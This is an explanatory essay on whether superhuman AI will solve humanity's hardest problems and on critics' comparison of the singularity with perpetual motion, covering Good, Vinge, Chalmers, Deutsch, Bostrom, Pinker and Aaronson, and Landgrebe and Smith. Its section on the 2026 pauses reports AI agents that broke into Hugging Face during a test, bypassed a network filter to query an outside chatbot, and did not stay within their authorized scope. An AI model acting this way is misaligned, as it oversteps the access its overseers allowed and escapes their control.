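# Whether superhuman AI will solve our hardest problems, and the comparison of the singularity with perpetual motion

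## The argument and the comparison with perpetual motion

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Some transhumanists hope to do this through medicine or genetics, but many look to artificial intelligence (AI). They expect machines smarter than any person to settle questions in science, medicine and even politics that people have failed to settle for generations. Several critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, have compared such machines to perpetual motion machines, because both are supposed to give something for nothing.

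The hope that superhuman AI will solve our hardest problems is a chain of separate claims, and critics who compare the singularity with perpetual motion mean different things by the comparison. It therefore covers several objections that need separate answers, and a critic can be right about one claim and wrong about the next.

### The argument in five claims

Set out in order, the transhumanist argument runs like this:

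1. Superhuman AI is physically possible.
2. People will build it.
3. It will improve itself.
4. It will solve problems beyond human reach.
5. People can therefore leave some hard problems to it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and some writers require more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition Rafizadeh quotes in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is superhuman only at chess, so it is not a superintelligence.

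The third claim is about recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems do the next round of improving. The second part of this definition is harder to meet. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, but the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that it did so inside a learning framework that people had designed and fixed. Nothing it learned about chess made it better at designing programs that learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding software and tests each change on programming problems, comes closer to recursive self-improvement because some of its changes also help it make later changes.

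Writers differ on how much the term "recursive self-improvement" should cover. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a strict usage to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who requires the improvement to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its scores on a task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term more broadly, including cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense is already under way, but this does not imply that improvement will become runaway.

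### Where the claims come from

The core of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably do the same again, and Good, a British mathematician, called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument is a short deduction from a definition, and its first step is hard to fault. But it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or what resources it would take, so the next improvement may be smaller than the last or need more resources.

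Good also wrote the line behind claim 5, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He added that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that is easily left out when the line is repeated. Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the event in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that "human history will have reached a kind of singularity" when they did. This is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades before, but about accelerating technology in general, whereas Vinge considered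 the creation of greater-than-human intelligence essential.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, then argued for most of the chain. For claim 1, he argued mainly that if people can match human intelligence in a machine, they can surely exceed it soon afterwards. For claim 2, he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily.

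He drew an analogy with evolution to support claims 3 and 4. Natural selection tests solutions in the real world, only as fast as organisms are born and die. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials even faster would bring about within a century developments that people had thought were a million years away, and would create still more intelligent successors at shorter and shorter intervals. The analogy is suggestive, but it assumes that a trial in the head gives the same result as one in the world, which is often uncertain for a new drug or alloy.

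Vinge expected the human era to end, and he counted extinction among the possible results. The optimistic version of the forecast owes more to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil also ties the forecast most closely to transhumanism proper, since he expects people to merge with the machines and become cleverer themselves.

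The word "singularity" is now used more loosely. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk announced in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that neither had defined it. He found several meanings in use, including technology beyond human control, the merger of people with AI, and a future that nobody can foresee. The word usually means the supposed turning point that an intelligence explosion would bring. In an intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement speeds up until machines far surpass people. David Thorstad, who rejects the idea, states it in testable form in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, as the claim that growth in a specific quantity, the general intelligence of artificial agents, will accelerate and that this acceleration will break human history in two.

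There is also a strict mathematical sense, singular growth, which means growth without bound in finite time. Let *A* stand for an AI system's capability and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *k* is a positive constant and *r* measures how strongly present capability feeds further growth. If *r* = 1, the growth is exponential: fast, but finite at every date. If *r* is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a definite moment. Take *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting capability of 1, with time in years. Then *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 after six months, 10 after nine-tenths of a year, and infinite at the end of the year. Most people who talk about the singularity do not mean this, but some of the objections to it make sense only if they do.

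A transhumanist can stop anywhere along the chain of five claims. Someone who wants longer lives and sharper minds through biology needs none of them, and Vinge himself thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers was probably an easier path than pure AI. Someone can also accept a later claim while rejecting an earlier one. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the runaway of claim 3 but still expects AI to help against asteroids, climate change and famine, a modest form of claim 4. By contrast, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, accepts something close to the first four claims but stops near the fifth. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he announced in 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, could improve itself and might outdo the best people in almost every field, and then argued against any "handover" of society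 to it.

### What perpetual motion is, and why nobody checks the drawings

A perpetual motion machine of the first kind does work with no energy source. In a typical design, a water wheel grinds corn and drives a pump that lifts the water back to the top. A mass *m* of water falling through a height *h* yields at most the energy *mgh*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. Lifting it back takes at least *mgh*, and friction wastes some energy in both directions, so none is left to grind the corn.

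Machines of the second kind are subtler because they conserve energy. An example is a ship that draws heat from the sea's enormous store, turns all of it into work at the propeller, and leaves slightly colder water behind. The second law of thermodynamics rules out such a ship because total entropy would fall. Taking heat *Q* from water at temperature *T* lowers the water's entropy by *Q*/*T*, and if all of *Q* becomes work, entropy does not rise anywhere else to make up for the loss. A real engine has to release part of its heat into something colder.

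Both arguments apply to every design, whatever its hinges or valves and however ingenious its inventor, so a physicist can reject a drawing without finding the specific mistake in it, confident that there is one. Patent offices are similarly skeptical. The United States office does not ordinarily ask applicants for a working model, but it does for perpetual motion machines.

The Academy of Sciences in Paris, however, resolved in 1775 to examine no more perpetual motion machines, some seventy years before physicists had a general law of energy conservation. The academicians relied on mechanical arguments and a long record of failures. They also objected that the search had ruined families and used up the money and talent of mechanics who might have done something useful. So a proposal can be dismissed unread because a law covers every case, or because of a record of failure and some idea of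 the harm the search does. The second ground is weaker because a record of failure can end, as it did for flying machines in 1903.

### Four things the comparison can mean

Critics who compare the singularity to perpetual motion are suggesting that proposals for it can be dismissed unread, as designs for perpetual motion machines can. Whether they are justified depends on what they mean by the comparison.

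The most ambitious meaning of the comparison is that superhuman AI would break a mathematical or physical law. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue for this in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), they argue that AGI runs into mathematical impossibilities analogous to the physical impossibility of perpetual motion. If they are right, claim 1 is false and the rest of the chain fails too. (They take AGI to include going beyond human intelligence, a higher bar than the usual one, but they hold that even matching it is impossible.) In a 2022 exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker grouped superintelligence with miracles and perpetual motion machines as something one can define without its being physically realizable.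 His follow-up remarks, about cost and dubious benefit, bear on claim 2. Lawrence's *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) looks for the law in thermodynamics. A footnote limits his argument to a "superintelligence singularity", which suggests that he is disputing claim 3.

On a different reading, the missing input is knowledge. A perpetual motion machine would produce work without fuel, and a closed loop, meaning a system that trains on its own output and receives no data or feedback from outside, would produce knowledge without evidence. This objection applies to claim 3, if the self-improvement is supposed to happen in such a loop, and to claim 4, because curing a disease depends on facts about bodies that reflection alone can't supply. Critics seem to imply the objection more often than they state it. The title of neuroscientist Erik Hoel's *superintelligence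 is a free lunch*, first published in 2017, fits this objection, but Hoel argues instead that whatever makes a mind better at some problems makes it worse at others, so no mind can excel at them all. He doesn't mention perpetual motion. It can also be hard to tell whether a loop is closed. AlphaZero, for example, needed no records of human games, but it received feedback after every game because the rules determined who had won.

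The third reading accepts that self-improvement can start but denies that it can continue without requiring more and more resources. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a post on an online forum, takes up the suggestion that recursive self-improvement resembles perpetual motion and looks for an equivalent of the thermodynamic proof against perpetual motion. It finds limits on what any computer can calculate and on how much heat it must shed, but no law against a system improving itself. An informal post cannot settle whether such a law exists, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that one does.

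Taken literally, this reading also misdescribes its target, because nobody is proposing a machine that runs without energy. Klainerman, who is sceptical of the whole scenario, describes the ambition as a system that keeps improving without human help while drawing on computing resources, power and data. Singular growth would be closer to perpetual motion, since a physical machine cannot reach infinite capability, but Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes the infinity will happen. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then. The comparison still raises a question about the returns on self-improvement, meaning how much further improvement each gain in capability makes possible. Poor returns would count only against claim 3, since people might still build a superhuman machine slowly, by their own efforts, and claims 1, 2 and 4 would not be affected.

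The last reading of the comparison concerns behavior rather than physics: a large promise changes what people do before anyone has kept it. Lawrence asks readers to imagine the car makers of 1925 investing heavily in the promise of a car that needs no fuel. The investors' conduct is as absurd as the engine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1994 magazine joke about people afflicted with the singularity, who keep explaining how pointless it is to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics and genetic engineering. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* criticizes talk of superintelligence for drawing attention away from who controls, checks and answers for the systems already in use.

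This objection to claim 5 is similar to the one the Paris academicians made against perpetual motion in 1775. It doesn't depend on a law of nature, and it could be sound even if the first four claims were all true, because a machine that will one day solve a problem may still arrive too late for the people who waited. Replying that superhuman AI breaks no physical law may answer Landgrebe and Smith, but it doesn't address this objection.

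## From "no physical law forbids it" to "it will be built"

People who reply that superhuman AI breaks no physical law usually start from the human brain. A brain is about 1.5 kilograms of tissue that obeys the same physics as everything else, and it can prove theorems and design bridges, so at least one arrangement of matter is intelligent. People who wanted to build flying machines in 1850 had similar evidence, because they could see birds fly. Perpetual motion has no such example, since nobody has found an animal, a star or a machine that does work without using up some supply of energy.

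Birds show only that something heavier than air can fly. Nobody could have concluded from birds alone that a machine would one day outfly them, or that anyone would pay for one. The argument from the brain has the same two gaps. The brain shows that human intelligence is possible, but not that superhuman intelligence is possible or that people will build it.

### The argument from the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two versions of the argument. In the first, the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, and a system that behaves roughly as a person does would be a human-level AI. The second starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they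 should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

A dualist who thinks a non-physical mind affects how neurons fire can reject the emulation version. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but thinks there is little evidence for this stronger kind, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled. Others accept that the brain is physical but deny that any computer program could do what it does. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require a computer, because if brains use some odd quantum process, engineers could build a device that uses it too. Landgrebe and Smith attack the emulation premise more directly. They argue that nobody can write down adequate mathematics for a system as complex as the brain.

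The evolutionary version of the argument is weaker if intelligence arose only through enormous luck, or through a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Our existence isn't evidence against this, because any creature able to ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. But luck matters most in a blind search, and engineers can guide theirs by examining working brains.

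Neither version yields more than a human-level machine. To argue for more, defenders say that human brains are far from the best that physics allows. Aaronson, in his exchange with Pinker, lists the constraints on them: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, people have to carry their brains around, and the body can supply only so much energy. Natural selection also never favored skill at algebraic number theory. None of these constraints applies to a building full of processors. It would be a strange coincidence if the physical limit on intelligence were just above the level humans happened to reach under them.

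This reasoning is good, but it is weaker than the argument for human-level machines, for which we already have an example. Chalmers admits that there may be no easy path from minds like ours to better ones, or that our ability to create intelligence could stop at our own level, but he finds neither very plausible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that intelligence has physical limits but adds that they may be too far off for any system to reach in practice. He is answering another computer scientist, Toby Walsh, who raises six objections to a runaway growth in intelligence but doesn't argue that AI will fail to become superhuman. The claim that superhuman AI is possible therefore has a good deal of support, even among sceptics.

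### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends a far more general claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that if the laws of nature allow a physical change to be made with given resources and in a given time, people can make it once they have the right knowledge.

A blog post, *Travelling at the speed of light*, reproduces Deutsch's argument that the third class is empty. If something were in that class, people would fail to do it whatever they knew, and their permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. The laws would then forbid the thing, which contradicts the assumption that it is in the third class. The argument is valid, but someone who thinks that some regularities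 are brute facts, with no explanation, can reject its main premise.

*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well that thing could keep its ability to perform it again. The description of a task must include all its necessary inputs and unavoidable outputs, including energy and waste. It follows that a device with an external power supply, such as any data centre, is not a perpetual motion machine.

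He also contrasts the conservation of energy, which rules out every perpetual motion machine, with the complaint that a particular axle exerts too little torque on the wheel. The complaint may be true, but it leaves the inventor free to spend years adjusting the axle. Anyone who says that superhuman AI is impossible in the way perpetual motion is needs an explanation as general as the conservation law. Complaints that a particular AI system makes silly mistakes or needs too much training data are like the complaint about the axle, because they leave developers free to try to fix the system.

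Deutsch's principle supports transhumanists less than they might hope. The difficulty lies in the condition "given the right knowledge", because the principle doesn't specify what that knowledge is or whether anyone will find it in ten years or ten thousand. The conditions on time and resources also matter, since physics could permit building a superintelligence eventually but forbid building one by 2030 with the chips available then.

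Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible but doubts much of what people infer from that. In an essay from the early 2010s, available on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argued that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, meaning that a computer can in principle emulate, in as much detail as one likes, anything the laws of physics require an object to do. He also wrote there that the field had made no progress whatever towards AGI in its six decades. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), a summary of one of his talks, lists the views that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign that it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

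Deutsch also doubts the intelligence explosion. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, quotes him as seeing "no reason to single out AI as a mould-breaking technology", since the world already has billions of humans. He bases this on his view that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone could understand. On this view, a machine might be faster than us or remember more, but it could not have thoughts that we could not understand. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) adds that our ancestors were "barely people" for most of the history of the species, though not because their brains were inadequate.

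On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel told Deutsch that more than a fifth of Americans in a national literacy survey could not manage tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. If they can't, intelligence seems to come in degrees, and there may be levels above ours as well as below. People can fail such a test because they lack schooling or interest, so the survey doesn't refute Deutsch. But even if he is right about understanding, speed and numbers could matter a great deal. The collection's reply to him is that digital minds would be fast and easy to copy, and that this would transform the world even if they were no deeper than ours.

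### The exchange between Pinker and Aaronson

Pinker and Aaronson also began with speed when they argued over superintelligence on Aaronson's blog in the summer of 2022. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) records the first round. Pinker first called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected AI research to bring "just better and better gadgets".

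Aaronson had no definition of superintelligence, so he gave an example: a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (The real Einstein needed about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of that is under four days.) In principle the program could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If similarly fast versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen joined it, and they could all confer with thousands of copies of themselves, they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He wanted one clear case that nearly everyone would call superintelligent, because then whether people can achieve it is "merely" an engineering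 question.

Pinker answered that Einstein was no genius in many areas, and cited his belief in the 1950s that only a world government could save mankind. He added that speed is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts among the theories before it was sped up. This answers the point about searching. It also means that Walsh's remark about a fast-thinking dog, that speed alone does not bring intelligence, doesn't apply to the example. The time experiments take would still limit how much such a machine could discover, but it is no reason to think the machine couldn't exist.

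In the second round, Pinker no longer called the word meaningless. Instead, he grouped superintelligence with perpetual motion machines and square circles. He granted that people could recognize a superintelligence if they saw one, but not that one could exist. He compared it to Superman's powers. Anyone can list them, and steroids do make people stronger, but nobody can scale up steroids until they produce Superman, because he comes from human imagination rather than an understanding of how things work.

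Aaronson responded by distinguishing coherent concepts, whose instances people could recognize, from physically realizable ones, whose instances could exist in the world. A square circle is neither, while a perpetual motion machine is coherent but presumably not realizable. If Pinker granted that superintelligence was coherent, he needed some reason to think it unrealizable. Aaronson gave reasons to think the opposite, citing the limits that the birth canal and energy supply place on the human brain. A perpetual motion machine would break the conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics, but Pinker had put superintelligence on the same list without naming any law that it would break.

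His next reply didn't name one either. He wrote that we still lack the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, and almost certainly always will. They are physically possible, but making one would be "formidably difficult and for dubious benefit". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* records that he had made a similar point years earlier about domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars.

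Nuclear vacuum cleaners are a better comparison than perpetual motion, because no law of physics forbids them. They are a counterexample to any argument that goes straight from "possible" to "will be built". Nobody makes them because a wall socket does the same job for pennies, so superhuman AI is like them only if something cheaper can do its job too. Pinker thought specialized tools could. In the first round, he asked why we shouldn't just build the best possible translator and the best possible protein-folding predictor, and said it didn't matter whether the best driver was also a good babysitter. That was a reasonable bet in 2022. Since then, companies have made a large business of general-purpose models that translate, write code and draft legal letters, apparently because training one system on everything is often cheaper than building a separate system for each task. Specialized systems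 are still better at some tasks, such as protein folding, but the objection that nobody has an incentive to build general ones no longer holds.

Aaronson answered that much of the disagreement comes down to timescale. Suppose someone in the nineteenth century had heard about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. A sceptic could have objected that even one of these was a wicked problem. That would have been sound advice to engineers starting a century of work, but it would not have shown that the device was incoherent.

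Allowing more time answers the "formidably difficult" half of Pinker's objection, since difficulties can be overcome with time, but it doesn't answer "dubious benefit", because nuclear vacuum cleaners have come no closer in sixty years. It also weakens the case for anyone hoping that AI will solve our problems, because if the machine is a century away, it won't help with the problems of this decade.

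Pinker's test case was driving. It has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in the output, and companies had spent heavily on it in pursuit of safety and profit. Yet in 2022 he judged that AI was still "years if not decades away" from surpassing people at it. Aaronson thought the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already nearly as safe as human drivers, at least as taxis in a city their makers had mapped in detail. He expected regulation and public fear to slow their spread.

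Waymo now sells rides with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Its own researchers reported in 2025, after nearly 57 million driverless miles, that its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. So "decades" was too pessimistic for taxis in mapped cities, although "years" was about right. The cars still drive only in areas the company has prepared for them, while a competent human can drive an unfamiliar mountain road in the snow. Pinker was also right that success would come from engineering aimed specifically at driving. But the example no longer supports the suspicion that a problem will stay unsolved because years of heavy investment have failed to solve it.

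### Chalmers's defeaters and Bostrom's conjecture

Neither Pinker's vacuum cleaner nor Aaronson's timescale settles whether people will build a machine that they could build. Some writers treat this as a separate thesis: *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a philosophy blog's attempt to organize the debate, lists an "Inevitability thesis" alongside an "Explosion thesis". Chalmers builds the gap into his argument. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises, and he attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each:

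1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, again absent defeaters. "Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so this timeline is much more cautious than Vinge's or Kurzweil's.

The arguments from emulation and evolution support the first premise. For the second, Chalmers relies on the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Having children isn't extendible, since getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, since programmers can improve the algorithm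 or train the system for longer. So brain emulation, the method that best shows machine intelligence to be possible, is by itself a poor way of getting beyond the human level. The third premise requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Against the singularity hypothesis* rejects this growth assumption as implausible.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters such as nuclear war, shortages of resources, disinclination, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. Even an AI+ might be disinclined, because it might conclude that creating a successor was not in its interests.

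Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, criticized it in an article carried by the IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. He took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way, and complained that Chalmers refused to define his terms. On that reading the argument would be nearly empty, because anything will happen unless something prevents it. The published paper does define the terms, and it limits what counts as a defeater. If people turn out to be unable to make a superhuman machine, or if self-improvement yields less and less, then a premise is false, and the failure doesn't count as a defeater. This commits Chalmers to the substantial claim that if superhuman AI never comes, the cause will be a catastrophe, a shortage or somebody's decision.

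He thinks decisions are the most likely of these to stop the process, though he finds it far from obvious that anything will. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that their government would not prevent such research, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993.

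In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This technological completion conjecture is a general version of the step from possible to built. The reasoning is that neglected technologies get easier while people work on other things, because instruments and general understanding improve until "even a tiny effort" is enough. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not, in the long run, whether it does.

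Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would ever produce it. Or people might never develop it, even though they could have and research in general continued. Human cloning is a better candidate for the second case than nuclear vacuum cleaners, because the conjecture is about capabilities and people can already clean carpets. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly reported cloning a person, and law and disapproval surely have much to do with that. The comparison is limited, because a cloned child would give no army or company an advantage over its rivals, and thirty years is short next to the long run Bostrom has in mind.

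The conjecture's main weakness as support for transhumanist hopes is that it only applies in the long run. It gives no dates, so it could be true even if the first superhuman machine arrived in the year 3000. It also depends on research continuing. And a capability can exist without anyone using it, as Bostrom points out, so even a completed technology might not cure anyone.

### The pauses of 2026

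Chalmers's motivational defeaters were long hypothetical. Then in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its rival Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

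In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company would stop all other training of its most capable models, along with their evaluation and use with tools. Days later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to the report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

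No law of physics forced these decisions, and OpenAI had already built the model it shelved. Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can happen is therefore a prediction about what companies and governments will choose, and in 2026 some of them chose to stop.

They didn't stop for long, though, or all together. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after the first pause became public. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its own. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, a policy that matches Vinge's argument from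 competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), while President Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI.

Chalmers's argument allows centuries for superhuman AI to arrive, so a pause of a few weeks at one or two companies makes no difference to it. To prevent the outcome he predicts, people in every country able to build such AI would have to keep refusing for generations, and nothing that happened in 2026 is evidence that they could. The pauses matter much more to a forecast that superhuman AI will arrive in a particular year, because several of them could easily delay its arrival.

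### When forecasters expect it

Early forecasts were mostly too early. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021. In 2010, Chalmers himself thought he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but that it was more likely than not before 2100.

Current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has two questions on AGI, neither of which requires a superhuman system. In July 2026, the pooled forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. This requires one system to pass a fairly undemanding conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an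 American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. That system must pass a two-hour conversation test against questioners who are trying to expose it, answer expert questions across many subjects, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI much more strictly, as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median arrival date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of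 AGI by 2050. The institute has warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The boldest predictions tend to come from the companies, and they are often about automating AI research, which is closer to claim 3 than to AGI in general. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its decision to stop training its most capable models could make that harder to achieve.

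## The claim that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI can never arrive, contrary to what all of these forecasts assume. They define AGI as an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They say nobody will ever build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

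They aren't hostile to AI, and they don't believe in a non-physical mind. Landgrebe founded a company that sells AI systems to insurers, and both men accept that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics. Pointing out that the brain is a physical object therefore doesn't refute them, because they agree that matter can be intelligent. They deny that anyone can write the program. Slightly simplified, their argument has five premises:

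1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, programmers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They conclude that AGI is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is. They also rule out the singularity, because they think only an AGI could design a machine more intelligent than itself and persuade people to help it get started.

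Landgrebe and Smith first published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, applies it to large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, and adds a chapter on the status of physics. Their short paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the case and answers some of their critics.

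### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith don't use "complex" to mean complicated. A system can have a great many parts and still follow equations that people can write down and solve. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed the book for the journal *Dialectica*, lists the seven properties that make a system complex in their sense:

- It evolves, gaining and losing elements and even kinds of element.
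- Its elements interact in different ways depending on what they are, as proteins do in a cell, whereas mass and velocity are all one needs to chart a simple Newtonian system.
- All four fundamental forces of physics typically act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages are a poor guide to what it will do.
- It is driven, meaning that a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
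- It depends on context, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

They count every living thing as complex, along with much of inanimate nature. They say that mathematics cannot adequately model even the flow of turbulent water, which is one of the simplest cases.

The argument in the 2026 paper relies mainly on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. A player with $100 tosses a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each leaves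 her with $90, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. The average rises because a few lucky players win very large sums, while nearly everyone else eventually loses almost all their money.

A machine learning model learns by reducing its average error on a sample of examples. A low error on the sample implies a low error later only if the later examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case occur as often as they did in the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because conversations and markets keep producing situations unlike the earlier ones, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later.

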